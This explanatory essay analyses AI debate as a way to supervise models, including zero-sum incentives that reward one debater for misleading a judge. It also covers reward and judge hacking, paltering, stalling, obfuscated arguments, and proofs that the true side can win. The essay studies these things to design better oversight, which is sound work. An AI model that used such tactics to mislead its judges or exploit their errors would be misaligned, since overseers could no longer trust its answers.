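# Why one debater must argue falsely in zero-sum AI debate, and what honesty can then mean

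## The debate game and three meanings of honesty

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems. Two models argue over a question, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, which determines each model's reward. The judge may be a human or a weaker model, and in the cases that matter it could not reliably answer the question alone. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that models playing this game well would give honest information far beyond what the judge could have worked out. Writing on debate has since used "honest" in several senses, and a debate can produce honesty in one sense without the others.

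### Why the judge needs help

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behavior more likely. Scoring is easy when a computer can check the result, such as a numerical answer or a program that must pass tests. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case, in which an AI agent carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. Such a project involves many decisions with more than one defensible option. It also has unwritten requirements, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then reporting the most surprising one. Even an expert would therefore struggle to grade the finished paper.

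A model trained on a weak judge's scores learns what the judge likes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems with a weaker model as the only source of reward. They used the answer key only to measure accuracy. The reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. Researchers call this reward hacking, or judge hacking when the model exploits a judge's errors.

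Debate adds a second model with an incentive to point out what the judge would miss. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a superhuman game-playing program, is good. But the novice can ask another copy of AlphaZero for the best countermove, then for the reply to that, and so on to the end of the game, when anyone who knows the rules can count the score. A full justification of the move would have to cover an enormous tree of possible continuations, but a single line of play between strong opponents is evidence about the whole tree and is short enough to follow.

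### The rules of the 2018 game

The basic game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximize its own probability of winning.

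One of the paper's sample questions is "Should we interview Eve?", which the debaters receive with a résumé and links to past work. To give it a definite answer, suppose the employer interviews everyone who has run a production database for at least three years. Eve's résumé lists 26 months of such work. The links lead to thousands of pages of records from a volunteer project, which include proof that Eve ran the project's database for another 14 months. The total is 40 months, so the correct answer is yes, but a judge with ten minutes would read the résumé and say no.

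Now suppose two debaters argue the question, with Alice answering yes and Bob answering no. Bob points out that the résumé adds up to only 26 months. Alice replies that the volunteer project supplies the rest, and quotes the log entries in which Eve takes over the database and later hands it on. Bob objects that this may have been a test database with no real users. Alice quotes an outage notice that Eve sent to the users. The judge has read three short extracts and has to settle one narrow dispute, which is much easier than reading the records.

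Irving and colleagues let debaters reveal small pieces of material that is too large for the judge to read, but this only works if the debaters cannot fake those pieces. Two debaters cannot usefully argue about a coin toss, for example, if nobody ever shows the coin. The judge's instruction is roughly to reward the debater who said the most useful true thing. The whole proposal depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie in this game, which Irving and colleagues regard as an empirical claim.

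In the 2018 design, the debate is part of training. Once the model is in use, it can stop after step 2, so an employer who asks about Eve gets a "yes" or a "no" without an opponent or judge. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might one day argue that an AI research agent is safe. In this outline, by contrast, the debates and the training based on them continue while the agent works, because a model that played well in training may drift once its circumstances change.

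### Rewards, self-play and equilibrium

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, write this as u₂ = −u₁, where u₁ and u₂ are the two debaters' payoffs. Experiments often divide a fixed total between the debaters instead. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, for instance, an answerer solves a problem and a critic argues that the solution is wrong. The judge gives eight independent votes, and each debater's reward is its share of them, so six votes for the answerer mean 0.75 for the answerer and 0.25 for the critic. Subtracting one half from each reward makes the two sum to zero, and the incentives stay the same because each debater still ranks its options in the same order.

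Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both behave honestly, but thought this would make things worse. Nobody has a definition of honesty precise enough to base a reward on, and two debaters who are rewarded together could collude on a consistent but false story. The judge depends on each debater having something to gain from the other's mistakes.

Debaters are usually trained through self-play, in which one model with one set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) plays both roles. Irving and colleagues favor this because it keeps the debaters evenly matched, whereas a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob could not refute. The opponent also improves along with the player. Kenton and colleagues give the shared model a different prompt for each role, let it reason privately before it speaks, and include examples of both roles in each training batch,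 all of which update the same weights. *SPIRAL* (2025), a method for training language models through competitive games, uses the same arrangement, so training optimizes a single model for opposing objectives. If Bob finds an argument that gets a judge to reject Eve, the update that reinforces it changes the weights that Alice will use in the next debate.

What should all this training converge to? The usual answer is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither debater gains by changing its own. Kovařík and Carey make the idea easier to handle by separating the choice of answers from the argument that follows, and treating the expected result of the argument as the payoff for the choice. Suppose that a debater who answers yes about Eve beats one who answers no in 90% of debates, and that two debaters who give the same answer have even chances. Alice's chance of winning is then:

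| | Bob answers yes | Bob answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Alice answers yes | 50% | 90% |
| Alice answers no | 10% | 50% |

Bob's chance is whatever remains. If both answer no, either one can raise its chance from 50% to 90% by switching. If they disagree, the one who answered no can raise its chance from 10% to 50% by switching. If both answer yes, neither gains by switching, so the only equilibrium is for both debaters to agree on the truth.

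That result depends on the judge. If the case for "no" has a 60% chance of beating the case for "yes", perhaps because the judge distrusts volunteer work, the same reasoning ends with both debaters answering no. Even if an equilibrium exists, training may not find it. Buhl and colleagues add that the relevant equilibrium is between policies, meaning whole ways of playing across all questions, since the model's weights determine how it plays every debate, not just the one about Eve.

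### False statements, lies and misleading truths

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives a traditional definition of lying that suits debate well enough, though philosophers disagree about how to define it. To lie is to tell another person something you believe to be false, intending that person to believe it. (Read strictly, this would rule out lying to a judge known to be a machine, but the requirement that the listener be a person doesn't matter for debate.) A false statement is not a lie if the speaker believes it. Suppose an outdated page in Eve's records gives the wrong end date for the volunteer work, and Bob repeats the date because he believes the page. He isn't lying. But if he has read the logs, knows that Eve ran the database, and tells the judge that she never touched it, he is lying.

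Bob can also mislead the judge with a true statement. Knowing about the other 14 months, he can say only that "her résumé lists 26 months of database work," intending to bring the judge to a false verdict. The encyclopedia calls this a palter. In its example, Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex this week. She answers, truthfully, that the ex has had mononucleosis for two weeks, and leaves out that they had a date the night before. In the sense that matters for debate, misleading includes both making false statements and selecting true ones to produce a false verdict.

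A debater can mislead without lying. In the first machine experiment by Irving and colleagues, two debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge who could not see the rest. They could not falsify a pixel, but the one defending the wrong digit could still choose which true pixels to show. A ban on false statements would not prevent this. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a web summary of the paper, gives the example of a debater who traces the lower curve of a 5 so that it will pass for a 6.

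Calling a model's statement a lie requires some account of what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a working definition in which a model's belief is what it answers when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive, provided that its answers to related questions agree. The benchmark then puts the model under pressure to say something else and compares what it says with that belief. This separates honesty from accuracy. A model that wrongly thinks Eve unqualified, and says so, is inaccurate but honest. If the same model argued for "yes" purely to win, it would be lying even though "yes" is the correct answer. Which debater is on the true side depends only on the answers, not on what either debater believes. The test counts only explicit falsehoods, so it would not count Bob's remark about the résumé as a lie.

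### What "debate makes models honest" can mean

The claim can be that honesty is the winning strategy, meaning that a debater who states and defends only what is true, as the rules prescribe, beats an opponent who is defending something false. Li and colleagues use "honest" in this sense when they call honesty a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the opponent does, and they support the term with formal guarantees.

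Honesty can instead be about how both debaters behave, meaning that neither lies to the judge or misleads it. Irving and colleagues hoped for this at equilibrium, in a game where, as they put it, no one is forced to lie. Buhl and colleagues also ask that both debaters be honest at equilibrium, but in their safety argument they define honesty as giving correct answers, which Ren and colleagues would call accuracy. Some designers don't require the second debater to be honest. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a protocol as successful if, at every equilibrium, the debater who gives the answer gets almost all questions right, and it sets no condition on how the opponent behaves.

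The claim can instead be about the trained model's tendency to say what it believes and not to mislead, across many situations, including those without a debate. Ren and colleagues distinguish a model's capabilities from its propensities, meaning what it tends to do under given conditions. People who hear that a training method "makes models honest" probably have this meaning of honesty in mind.

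Suppose we change Eve's case so that the experimenter assigns the sides, and Alice must defend yes while Bob must defend no. Both have read the records and know that the answer is yes. Suppose also that Alice wins 90% of the time by quoting the genuine log entries, and that inventing evidence would only lower her chances. Bob can no longer switch to yes, and he wins nothing if he concedes. His best play is to recite the 26 months and cast doubt on the logs, which wins him one debate in ten. Honesty is then the winning strategy for the debater with the true answer, but the debaters' behavior is not all honest, because Bob tries to mislead the judge in every debate.

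## Checking whether the rules force one debater to argue falsely

With assigned sides, Bob tries to mislead the judge in every debate about Eve, even though he knows the right answer. Four features of the game combine to produce this, and a designer can look for them in the rules before running any debates:

- One right answer: exactly one of the two answers is correct.
- Opposite sides: the debaters must defend different answers.
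- One winner: the judge picks one answer, its defender wins, and the other debater loses.
- No gain from conceding: a debater who concedes earns no more than one who argues and loses.

The first two features put exactly one debater on the false side. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, the rewards are:

| | True side's reward | False side's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Judge picks the correct answer | 1 | 0 |
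| Judge picks the incorrect answer | 0 | 1 |

The false side gets a reward of 1 exactly when the judge picks the incorrect answer. If the judge errs with probability p, the false side's expected reward is p and the true side's is 1 − p, so the false side can learn to win more often only by learning to cause more errors.

If Bob concedes, the judge picks "yes" and Bob earns 0, but he earns 0.1 on average by arguing. Conceding would lose him nothing only if the judge never erred, and such a judge would not need a debate. If the judge's errors follow a pattern, Bob may also be able to raise p with practice. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites Voudouris and colleagues as showing that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win.

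The rules "force" Bob to argue falsely only in the sense that they reward him for nothing else. A model with a strong habit of honesty might concede anyway, but it would get a reward of 0 each time, and training would weaken the habit. The derivation also doesn't show that Bob lies, since he may sincerely believe that the answer is no, but his reward depends on the judge getting the answer wrong whether or not he believes it.

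A model that answers alone may also learn to fool its judge, but it can always try to earn its reward by answering correctly. Bob doesn't have that option, because the experimenter has assigned the correct answer to Alice.

### Changing one rule at a time

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski proposes a game in which conceding scores better than losing. A human scores each turn as it comes. A debater gains 1 point for an apparently decisive refutation, and its opponent loses 2. Conceding or giving an unconvincing reply scores 0. If Bob convinces the judge by reciting the 26 months on Eve's résumé, he gains 1 point, but he loses 2 when Alice produces the logs, so he would have done better to concede. More generally, if Alice refutes him with probability q and the exchange ends there, Bob's expected score is 1 − 2q. A misleading objection is then better than conceding only if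 q is below one half. If a refuted debater lost 1 point instead of 2, Bob's expected score would be 1 − q, which is never negative, so he might as well try.

The same arithmetic can also give an honest debater a reason to let a false answer stand. Suppose Alice opens with a false answer and Bob knows what is wrong with it. If Alice can find a convincing false reply to his objection more than half the time, Bob does better to concede. Rohin Shah, later a co-author of Kenton and colleagues' experiments, raised this problem in the comments, and Demski agreed that it was serious. Demski also acknowledged that the essay gives little reason to prefer this scoring to a zero-sum game.

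Telling the critic to concede when a solution is correct is no substitute for rewarding it for doing so. In their mathematics experiments, Kenton and colleagues tried one prompt that called the critic an "Honest Broker" with a duty to confirm correct solutions, and another that told it not to call a solution correct even if it could find no mistake. Under both prompts, the critic's reward came from votes against the solution. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, and both prompts led to the same adversarial behavior.

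Another option is to let both debaters win. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer offers a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and both can win or lose. A critic who sees a correct solution can say so and win, so nobody has to argue against it. But the paper tests existing models without training any on these rewards, so its results don't show how models would behave under that training. A critic who agrees with the proposer also benefits if the solution is accepted, right or wrong, which is the kind of collusion that worried Irving and colleagues.

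Shared losses can also discourage honest criticism. Demski quotes an example from Kovařík in which a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but with a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will mention the flaw if a confused judge declares a draw, but not if the rules punish both debaters for an inconclusive debate. However, when draws are allowed, a false side that can't win can still aim to confuse the judge. Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in some preliminary experiments, but this did no better than training without a critic.

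A designer can also drop the requirement to defend opposite answers. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, for example, the payoffs stay zero-sum, but the second debater only assigns probabilities to the first debater's claims. More simply, the rules can let both debaters choose their answers, so Alice and Bob can both answer yes.

Whether he does so depends on what happens when the answers match. If the judge then gives each debater an even chance, Bob does best to agree. But if the designer discards debates with matching answers because there is nothing to settle, and rewards neither debater, Bob has no chance of winning by agreeing and a 10% chance by disagreeing. One debater then argues falsely again, although the rules don't require it. Demski at first expected debaters to avoid matching answers because a match rules out a win, but then accepted that they would prefer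 a draw to a loss.

Letting debaters choose their own answers doesn't remove every reason to mislead. If Alice and Bob both answer yes and the judge must still pick a winner, each can gain by misrepresenting the other's argument, though neither needs the judge to get the answer wrong.

### The two games in the 2018 paper

Irving and colleagues intended the debaters to choose what to argue for. Under the heading "No one is forced to lie", they explain that both debaters may argue for the same thing. They don't want a debater whose job is to fool the judge, because nobody can say in advance what fooling the judge means and because it would mean explicitly training models for deception.

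Elsewhere in the paper, however, they fix the sides. To analyze debate mathematically, they replace the human judge with a fast algorithm H, which outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no. In a debate of two statements, Alice chooses a statement x to get a yes, and Bob chooses a reply y to get a no. Alice can win on a question q if

∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that there is some statement x that gets a yes whatever Bob replies. If the correct answer is no, Alice is on the false side and can't switch. The fixed opposition has a purpose here. A yes from the judge is informative because Bob has looked for the best objection and failed to find one that works. If he were free to agree with Alice, she might get a yes without facing any objection.

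The experiments also assign the sides. In the game with handwritten digits, Irving and colleagues name one debater as honest and the other as the liar in advance. They also describe a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which animal it shows in front of a judge who can't see the photograph. They recommend choosing sides at random "so that one agent is forced to lie", because both people might otherwise be inclined to tell the truth.

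The passage about nobody being forced to lie is consistent with this, because it describes a different game. In that game, the debaters choose their own answers, so one who expects "no" to lose can answer "yes" instead. In the experiments, the experimenter assigns the answers, and the debaters can only decide how to argue. This is the same position debaters reach in the free game once they have given opposite answers, so the experiments show what a debater can expect from defending a false answer. Irving and colleagues use them this way, reasoning that if the honest player beats any liar, honesty is the optimal strategy, and a debater trained to play optimally would become honest. That only follows if debaters can choose their answers. The liar in the experiment has to keep lying however often it loses, so training models under the experiment's rules would put a false side in every debate.

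Even in the free game, debaters are committed to their answers once they have stated them. In one of the paper's examples, the question is where to go on vacation, and Alice answers Alaska while Bob answers Bali. If Alice then changes her answer to Hawaii, she should lose, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. A debater who discovers halfway through that its answer is wrong therefore stays on the false side until the end. Irving and colleagues suggest a variant with different agents at each step, so that no agent has a reason to defend another's earlier mistake. But the judge would then have to score individual statements, which may be much harder than judging a whole debate.

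### Who ends up on the false side

Debate designers settle the sides in three main ways. One is to assign them at random, so that both answers have a defender whatever the model believes. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) did this for questions with two possible answers in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. In *Open consultancy*, Fabien Roger discusses the worry that letting a model choose its side may be less safe than assigning one at random if the model is untrustworthy and knows more than the judge. He argues that letting it choose can still work, provided that training makes its answers and justifications as convincing as possible.

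Another way is to let the answerer choose an answer and make the critic oppose it. Kenton and colleagues (2024) call this open debate. One debater defends the answer the model would give if asked directly, and the other defends the remaining one. The later mathematics experiments work similarly, since the reward makes the critic oppose whatever answer the answerer gives. Kenton and colleagues describe that game as having no assigned sides, which is true of the answerer but not of the critic.

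The remaining way is to let both debaters choose their answers, as in the 2018 rules and in Kovařík and Carey's formal game, where the debaters choose simultaneously. The 2024 study left this version to future work.

Suppose the answerer is right 75% of the time, which is about the best accuracy that debate training reached in the mathematics experiments. When both debaters choose freely, suppose that each is right 75% of the time. In 100 debates on yes-or-no questions, the false sides are then distributed as follows:

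| How the debaters get their sides | Answerer on the false side | Critic on the false side | Total false sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Answerer chooses, critic opposes | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Both choose freely | 25 | 25 | 50 |

With random assignment or free choice, "answerer" and "critic" are just names for the two debaters. But if the critic must oppose the answer, it is on the false side whenever the answer is correct. An answerer with accuracy a is then on the false side in a share 1 − a of debates, and the critic in the remaining share a. Raising the answerer's accuracy therefore shifts false advocacy to the critic without reducing the total. At 95% accuracy, the critic would be on the false side in 95 debates out of 100 and the answerer in the other 5.

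The open debates in the 2024 study show this because Kenton and colleagues produced them by relabeling existing debates. They took the debates with randomly assigned sides and looked up which debater had received the answer the model would have chosen. The new labels changed which role had the false side, but each transcript still had exactly one false side.

In self-play, the same weights learn from both roles, so the total share of training examples that argue the false side matters more than how those examples are split between the roles. If each role supplies half of the examples and the answerer is right 75% of the time, that share is ½ × 25% + ½ × 75% = 50%. It would still be 50% if the answerer were always right.

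Free choice reduces the total, but the judge may lose the benefit of disagreement. If the two debaters make their mistakes independently, both are right in about 56 debates out of 100, they disagree in 38, and both are wrong in 6. Two copies of the same model, however, are likely to make many of the same mistakes. If they make all the same mistakes, both are right in 75 debates and both are wrong in the other 25, where nobody defends the correct answer.

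The count also depends on what the judge is deciding. In the mathematics debates, the judge rules on the final answer, not the reasoning. A critic can truthfully point out a skipped step in a solution with a correct answer, but it gains only if the judge then wrongly rejects that answer. If the judge were ruling on whether the solution was complete, the same critic would be arguing for the correct verdict.

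### Questions without one right answer

Suppose the employer never decided whether volunteer work counts toward Eve's three years. Both "yes" and "no" are then defensible, so the rules don't force either debater to argue for a false conclusion. Either can still mislead the judge, for example by denying that the logs exist. The judge's verdict also means less, since a win for one answer doesn't show that the other was wrong. The social science projects that Li and colleagues study involve many defensible choices, so they would often raise questions like this.

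A designer may ask which answer is better so that neither debater has to argue falsely, but one of them often still must. Alaska and Bali may both be good places for a vacation, but if Alaska would suit the traveler slightly better, Bob's claim that Bali is the better choice is false. If both would suit the traveler equally well, both debaters are overstating their case.

Both answers can also be wrong, one more than the other. Kovařík and Carey allow for this by measuring an answer's distance from the truth. In one version of their game, a debater's reward is the distance between its opponent's answer and the judge's final estimate, minus the distance between its own answer and that estimate. Suppose the question is how many months Eve has run a production database. The truth is 40, Alice answers 52 and Bob answers 26. If the judge settles on 40, Alice earns 14 − 12 = 2. If the judge settles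 on 52, she earns 26. Bob likewise earns most if the judge settles on 26 or less. Both debaters therefore gain by moving the judge away from the truth, even though Alice's answer is closer to it. Debaters in this model can only reveal true facts, so they would have to move the judge by choosing which facts to reveal.

Sometimes the honest answer is that nobody can tell. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater for admitting ignorance, but only if it successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. Alice might say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare with confidence. To rebut her, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali. He would fail if Alice could answer with an advantage of Alaska that the judge considers incomparable to it. The judge has to decide carefully how much justification to require, because if "we can't know" wins too easily, debaters will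 say it about everything. The designers would notice that, but they might not notice a debater answering confidently when it should have admitted ignorance, if its opponent couldn't win by pointing this out.

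## Proving that the side with the true answer can win

When Bob has to defend a false answer, the designer relies on Alice to beat him. The 90% win rate in Eve's case was only an assumption. Experiments can measure how often the side with the true answer wins, but only for particular questions and judges. A proof can cover every opponent and a whole class of questions. Such proofs show that honesty is the winning strategy if certain conditions hold, and the designer needs to check that they do.

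### Completeness and soundness

Suppose that Alice always argues for yes and Bob for no. A guarantee that the true side can win then has two parts:

- Completeness: if the correct answer is yes, an honest Alice wins with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
- Soundness: if the correct answer is no, an honest Bob holds Alice's chance of winning to at most s, whatever she does.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, require c to be above one half and s to be below it. In symbols, where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every":

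Correct answer yes: ∃A ∀B: P(judge says yes) ≥ c

Correct answer no: ∃B ∀A: P(judge says yes) ≤ s

Here A and B stand for Alice's and Bob's strategies. Alice's strategy comes first in the completeness condition, so a single strategy has to work against every strategy Bob might use. If the order were ∀B ∃A, she could use a different strategy against each of his. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, every move can be beaten, but no single move beats all the others.

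In these definitions, honesty is a property of a strategy. The protocol describes how an honest Alice and an honest Bob would play, and whichever of them has the correct answer can win by playing that way. If Eve qualifies, completeness means that Alice can win by playing honestly, whatever Bob does. Soundness gives Bob the same guarantee if Eve doesn't qualify. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the debater with the correct answer can always secure the larger expected reward, and they give this as a reason to train models on the game through self-play.

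### Debaters with limited computing power

Irving and colleagues' mathematical analysis assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the best objection. Real models can't, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues looked for protocols in which the honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. They call this doubly-efficient debate because the judge also does little work.

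Their simplest protocol has three steps:

1. Alice writes out every step of the calculation that leads to her answer.
2. Bob points to one step and says that it is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step. Alice wins if it is correct, and Bob wins if it isn't.

In Eve's case, Alice could list the months when Eve ran a production database, with a document for each and a running total. Bob can't identify an error if every entry is correct. If the final answer is wrong, at least one entry must be wrong, and Bob can find it by redoing the list himself. The judge checks only one entry, however long the list is. For a calculation of T steps, each honest debater's work grows roughly in proportion to T, while the number of questions a human must judge stays constant.

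A second protocol allows for people who disagree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a review of research on caffeine and learning, where one step is deciding whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. Alice states the probability that a human rater would find one, say three quarters. If Bob disputes this, the judge polls a group of raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters. The proof requires that small errors in these probabilities can't add up to a large change in the final answer. The proof gives c = 3/5 and s = 2/5, so the honest side wins at least 60% of the time. A majority vote over about 130 independent repetitions would raise that to 99%.

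In these theorems, the "correct" answer is the one that human judgment would give if people checked every step. If the raters all wrongly dismissed volunteer work, the correct answer about Eve would be "no" under the theorem, and an honest strategy would be one that led the judge to "no". Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a similar guarantee can hold when human judgment is wrong on some questions, so their proofs don't rule out judge hacking.

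### Flaws that neither debater can find

Writing out every step can take far too long, because a model may have learned shortcuts that solve a problem quickly but would take a person millions of steps to justify. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up to the 2023 work, considers letting Alice write a summary and expand only the step that Bob disputes. If the summary has 1,000 steps, and each stands for 1,000 steps that a person could check, Alice writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. But Bob has to know which step of the summary to dispute.

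*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* uses prime numbers to illustrate the difficulty. Suppose N is the product of two very large primes, and the debaters are asked whether N is prime. The correct answer is no, and both debaters can find this out quickly with the Miller–Rabin test, which can detect that a number has factors without finding them. Alice answers yes anyway. She divides the numbers between 1 and N into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor.

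Bob knows that at least one of the ten claims is false. To be sure of choosing a false one at every stage, he would have to find a factor of N, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer. The security of RSA encryption depends on this. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either. If Bob chooses at random, Alice keeps dividing the range he picks into ten smaller ones until one number is left. Only two numbers in the original range are factors, so Bob's choices lead to one of them with probability about 2/N. The judge checks the last number, almost always finds that it isn't a factor, and declares Alice the winner.

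Bob could tell the judge that the argument contains a mistake he can't locate. But if he were on the false side, he could make the same complaint about a long, correct argument. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the problem also emerged on its own in earlier experiments, so it isn't limited to puzzles from cryptography.

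Bob has a winning strategy, which is to choose the range that contains a factor at every stage, but he can't work out which range that is. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) makes the general point that a winning strategy may exist even if no one can find it. A useful guarantee must therefore limit the computation that the honest strategy needs. The 2023 protocol has such a limit, and it avoids the problem because Alice would have to write out a check of every number up to N, which she can't do. The drawback is that debaters can only handle questions for which they can write out the whole argument.

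### A protocol that makes honest play dominant

Li and colleagues let Alice summarize, but limit how delicate her argument can be. In their example, a claim about statistical method counts as true if more than half of the published papers in a field are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds of the papers meet both conditions.

Suppose there are 90 papers, so Alice says that 60 of them support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 45 really do, and at least 15 of Alice's 60 entries are wrong. Bob picks one of the 60 at random. His chance of picking a wrong entry is at least 15/60, or 1/4, and he doesn't need to know which papers are bad. His chance depends on how much room Alice's argument leaves for error:

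| Papers that Alice says support the claim | Fewest wrong entries if the claim is false | Chance that a random pick is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 90 | 45 | 1/2 |
| 60 of 90 | 15 | 1/4 |
| 54 of 90 | 9 | 1/6 |
| 46 of 90 | 1 | 1/46 |

With 46 papers, one mistake is enough to overturn the conclusion, and Bob would probably miss it. The rules therefore let him object that the argument is too sensitive to single mistakes, and Alice loses if he is right.

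Li and colleagues measure this with fractional block sensitivity. A group of Alice's subclaims is critical if reversing her answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more, keeping the total as small as possible while making the weights in every critical group add up to at least 1. This smallest total is the argument's sensitivity. Bob then picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight.

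If Alice's conclusion is wrong, her wrong subclaims form a critical group, because correcting them would correct the conclusion. Their weights add up to at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1 divided by the sensitivity. In the example with 60 papers, each of the 60 gets a weight of 1/15 and the rest get zero, so the total is 4 and the chance is the same 1/4.

A judge may not be able to tell whether even a single paper is correct, so the debate repeats the process at several levels:

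1. Alice answers the question, breaks it into subclaims, and answers each of those. By a rule that everyone accepted in advance, her answers to the subclaims must imply her main answer.
2. Bob calculates the argument's sensitivity. Alice loses if it is above a fixed limit, ρ.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random according to the weights, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way.
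4. After d levels, a human checks the one claim that is left. Alice wins if her answer to it is correct.

Each time, Bob moves from a wrong answer to another wrong answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ. If Alice's original answer is wrong, it follows that

P(Alice loses) ≥ 1/ρᵈ.

With a limit of 4 and three levels, this is only 1/64, so a wrong answer could survive 63 debates out of 64. The designer therefore runs the debate many times and rejects Alice's answer if she loses even once. An honest Alice with a correct answer still has it accepted, because she wins every time. In this case, 293 debates, each using one human check, would catch a wrong answer with a probability of 99%. Breaking every claim into 90 subclaims at all three levels and checking everything would take 90³ = 729,000 checks. In general, for the chance of missing a wrong answer to shrink as questions get longer, the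 number of debates must grow in proportion to ρᵈ log n, where n is the length of the question.

These guarantees make honest play a dominant strategy for both debaters. This result is stronger than the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, where Bob's winning strategy may depend on how Alice plays and he only has to do well on average across questions. Li and colleagues argue that dominant strategies are easier to train for, though they don't test this on any models.

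The limit on sensitivity also deals with the argument about prime numbers. Alice's claim that none of ten ranges contains a factor has a sensitivity of 10, because a single false subclaim would overturn it. With a limit of 4, she loses immediately. If she used four ranges at a time instead, after three levels she would still be defending a claim about 1/64 of the numbers up to N, far too many for a human to check.

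However, the same limit can make a true answer lose. Eve needs 36 months of experience and has 40. If Alice lists the 40 months as separate subclaims, at least five would have to be wrong for Eve not to qualify. The sensitivity is therefore 40/5 = 8, so with a limit of 4 Alice loses although she is right, and Bob wins for the false side by making an accurate objection. Completeness only covers questions that Alice can break down within the sensitivity limit, into subclaims that she can answer correctly. The designer could raise the limit to 8, but the guaranteed chance of catching a wrong answer in one three-level debate would then fall from 1/64 to 1/512.

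Li and colleagues consider the restriction reasonable because people should distrust a conclusion that rests on many fuzzy judgments and would change if any one of them changed. They also prove that other protocols can't avoid the need for many human checks if they can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. For example, if an argument has a sensitivity of 4 at each of three levels, any such protocol needs at least 63 human checks to be right 99% of the time.

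### Debates without lies that still go wrong

Kovařík and Carey show that the true side can lose even in their model, where debaters can only reveal true facts. The judge hears up to N facts from each debater and updates correctly on each one, but ignores that the debaters chose which facts to reveal. If the answer depends on no more than N facts, either debater can reveal all of them alone, and the true side wins. If it depends on even one more, the judge's conclusion can be as far from the truth as possible.

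Eve's résumé falls ten months short, so suppose Alice has to prove ten more months and can prove one with each statement. She wins if she gets ten statements, but with nine she loses if the judge counts only proven months and Bob doesn't help her. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair, because one answer takes much more evidence to establish than the other.

They describe two other ways for a debate to fail. The answer may stay uncertain until the last fact is revealed, as when the question is whether an odd or even number of statements are true. A debater may also stall. For example, Bob could point out a gap in the server logs that looks damaging until Alice uses one of her statements to show that the project was moving to a new server that week. With enough such gaps, Bob can exhaust the judge's patience before Alice gets to her main evidence.

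Debate does better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence. Each fact then moves the judge's belief by a fixed amount, and each debater does best to start with its strongest. Suppose Alice has three facts of strength 2 for "yes", while Bob has one of strength 3 and one of strength 1 for "no". After one fact each, the judge leans toward "no" by 1, but after all five, the judge leans toward "yes" by 2. A short debate therefore favors the side with the single strongest fact, and the judge's error depends on how much more unused evidence one side has than the other.

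Short debates can also work well when a few facts matter much more than the rest. Kovařík and Carey analyze a case in which each fact can affect the answer only half as much as the one before, and each statement reveals one binary digit of a fact. If the answer could vary by at most L in total, the error after N statements from each debater is at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N rounded down. After 16 statements from each debater, for example, the error is at most L/16.

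A designer usually won't know which of these cases applies. Kovařík and Carey suggest checking how much the debaters' rewards change when they speak in the opposite order. If the change is large, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

### What the guarantee leaves to the false side

Suppose completeness holds perfectly (c = 1) and Alice plays the honest strategy. Bob then loses whatever he does, earning 0 whether he denies that the logs exist, recites the 26 months, or concedes. His reward gives him no reason to prefer one of these to another, so the guarantee doesn't determine what he says.

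There are therefore equilibria in which Alice is honest and Bob honestly concedes, and others in which Alice is honest and Bob lies. Training could end up in either kind.

Bob is indifferent here only because the judge never errs. The guarantee for Brown-Cohen and colleagues' second protocol allows the false side to win up to 40% of individual debates, so a debater may still gain by lying.

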